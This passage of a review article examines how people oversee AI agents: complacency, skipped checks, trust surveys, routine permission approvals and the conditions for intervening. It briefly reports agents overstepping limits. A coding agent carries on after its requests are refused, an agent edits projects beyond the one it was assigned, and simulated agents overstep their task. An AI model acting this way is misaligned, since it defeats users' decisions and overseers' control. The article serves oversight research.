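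Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The result is consistent with automation complacency, although one correct task seems like very little to restore people's trust.

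### Choosing not to check, and not noticing

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. These users checked the AI's work more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time, uninterested in the task or confident in the AI. One user checked at first but stopped once the AI was doing a good job.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Seventy per cent of survey respondents watched agents more closely when the work was important or risky, and 32 per cent watched less after the agent had performed reliably. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, said they read none of the code, tested that it worked and shipped it.

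Choosing to check less can be sensible. Someone who lets an agent sort holiday photographs unsupervised may have decided that a mistake would matter too little to justify the time needed to find it. One of the AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew that they were accepting work unchecked and called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness.

Other lapses went unnoticed at the time. One user said that when they were really busy, they might not realise they were doing it. Another became careful again only after discovering that the AI had cited an article that did not exist. Interviews cannot show how common such lapses are, because people can report only the ones they later discovered. In the programming experiment, participants missed errors while feeling confident, which suggests that more lapses go unreported.

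The two problems need different remedies. Someone who decided not to check the code already knows it is unchecked, so a reminder gives them no new information. A reminder might help someone who mistakenly believes they checked it. That person may need to know what the passing checks did not cover.

How much a user interacts with an agent is a poor sign of how well they oversee it. One interviewee pointed out that even a long conversation can be mindless if the user's replies are mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". In the programming experiment, participants spent 62 per cent of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, and 43 per cent on tasks where they did not. Some may have been reading or thinking, though there is no way to confirm this from the logs.

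Displaying the agent's reasoning doesn't help if people don't read it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42 per cent of respondents said they sometimes skipped it or read less of it because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. There can be a lot to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words, to find which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart.

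Neither interview study measured felt agency, although one AI user worried about being responsible for actions that something else had taken on their behalf. Like the low ownership scores for AI-written code, this worry concerns how people relate to the work and does not show how well they check it.

### A survey of trust, checking and control

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found little support for the usual assumption that people who trust a system more will check it less. Pyae surveyed 153 people, mostly students and daily chatbot users, who rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements including "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". The correlation between these two ratings was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17).

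This makes a strong relationship unlikely but does not rule out a weak one. When Pyae removed five people who gave the same answer to every rated item, the correlation became −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04). That range is consistent with either no relationship or a modest tendency for trusting people to check less.

Each person answered the cross-sectional survey only once, so it can show whether people who report more trust also report more checking, but not how a person's checking changes as their trust grows. Careful people might check often, find the chatbot mostly right and come to trust it, while growing trust might also lead each of them to check a little less. These two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

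Self-reports are another problem because people may overstate how much they check or count a glance as a check. In the survey, 67 per cent agreed that they double-check. In the programming experiment, nearly everyone did an extra check, but most silent defects remained.

Pyae also found that people rated their satisfaction with chatbots higher (4.22 on average) than their sense of control (3.33), a difference of 0.72 standard deviations. Pyae concludes that good results do not by themselves produce a sense of agency. That is plausible, but the averages come from different questions, and people may agree more readily that a tool is helpful than that they are in control. Asking the same people about similar work done without a chatbot would show whether the chatbot lowers their sense of control.

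This survey measured something close to felt agency, but with only one question about perceived control, and Pyae does not give its exact wording. The correlation between perceived control and double-checking was 0.06. If feeling less in control made people check less, we would expect a clearly positive correlation. With 153 people, though, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.22. The question was also about control over chatbots in general, not whether people felt they had caused a particular result.

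Perceived control was more closely related to how comfortable people felt telling the chatbot it was wrong (0.30). Feeling in control may make people more willing to object, or objecting successfully may make them feel in control.

### When approval becomes routine

A common proposal for keeping people in charge is to make agents ask permission more often. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were always in control because the agent would ask before taking any consequential action. But pressing "allow" probably doesn't give people much sense of agency. In the flight simulator, people felt less agency when all they did was engage the autopilot's manoeuvre.

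The main objection to permission prompts is that people stop reading them. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of their survey respondents about permissions; 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. The researchers did not measure felt agency or observe people's decisions directly.

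Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly approve 93 per cent of its requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a careful user would approve just as many if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless. The important measure is how often users approve requests they should refuse.

Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that comes closer to measuring this. 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Letting people write rules in advance blocked even less overreach than asking them about each action. Most of their rules told the agent to ask, so the prompts came back.

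It matters which approval prompts remain, not only how many are removed. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that agents should stop for approval before steps that are consequential or hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the action affects other people. For example, an agent might open a file without approval but would need it to send a payment.

Fewer prompts could also make harmful requests easier to notice. If an agent makes 100 requests and two are harmful, a user who sees them all gets one harmful request in every 50. If the agent asks about only ten, including both harmful ones, the rate rises to one in five. The harmful requests should then be harder to miss, as targets are in baggage screening when they appear more often. Choosing the ten is difficult, however, because a system that wrongly classes a harmful action as harmless would never ask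 about it.

The survey offers some support for selective prompts, because 77 per cent of respondents said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Shi and DiFranzo studied public documents about agents rather than studying users. Of the 63 documents, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only six made clear where the agent would stop for a checkpoint and two explained how to recover from a wrong action. Developers may have controls they do not describe publicly.

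Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem goes beyond boredom with prompts, because extended use of AI weakens the attention, skills and critical thinking that oversight requires. They recommend adding obstacles at well-chosen moments, and training and rotating the people who supervise. Their position paper draws on earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation, and does not test whether these measures preserve people's ability to oversee agents.

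Even a careful refusal may not achieve what the user wanted. One practitioner turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Another practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent also changed other projects. When a user answers prompts about one command at a time, the answers do not show the agent which goals or methods the user has ruled out.

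### What a person needs to intervene

Passi and Singh argue that developers rely on confirmation prompts partly because they are easier to build than an understandable account of what the agent has done. In their view, to intervene in time, users need to know what the agent can do and how it fails, see the relevant actions, and have real control over its behaviour.

One example comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on research tasks. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers discovered the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

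Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher first checked whether the left and right legs alternated, as they do when a fly walks. Like entering a charge and an equal refund, this check depends on knowing what a correct result should look like. It would catch a mix-up in the leg data but might miss a one-frame shift.

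These cases show how reviewing only the result can fail, but they come from observing one team. Passi and Singh did not measure sense of agency or test whether people catch more errors when all their conditions are met.

One recommendation is that organisations give overseers enough time, training and authority to halt an agent or demand a rerun. Otherwise, overseers risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they could not have prevented. Authority to stop an agent may also increase overseers' sense of agency, but even if it does not, it would let them act on the faults they find.

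One recommendation for developers is to let users click on part of an answer to see the steps and reasoning behind it. The new interface for Magentic-UI already linked each requirement to the relevant evidence, but its users caught no more wrong answers than people with the ordinary trace. Developers who add such links should therefore test whether they help users catch planted errors, rather than rely on whether users find the agent's work easier to follow.
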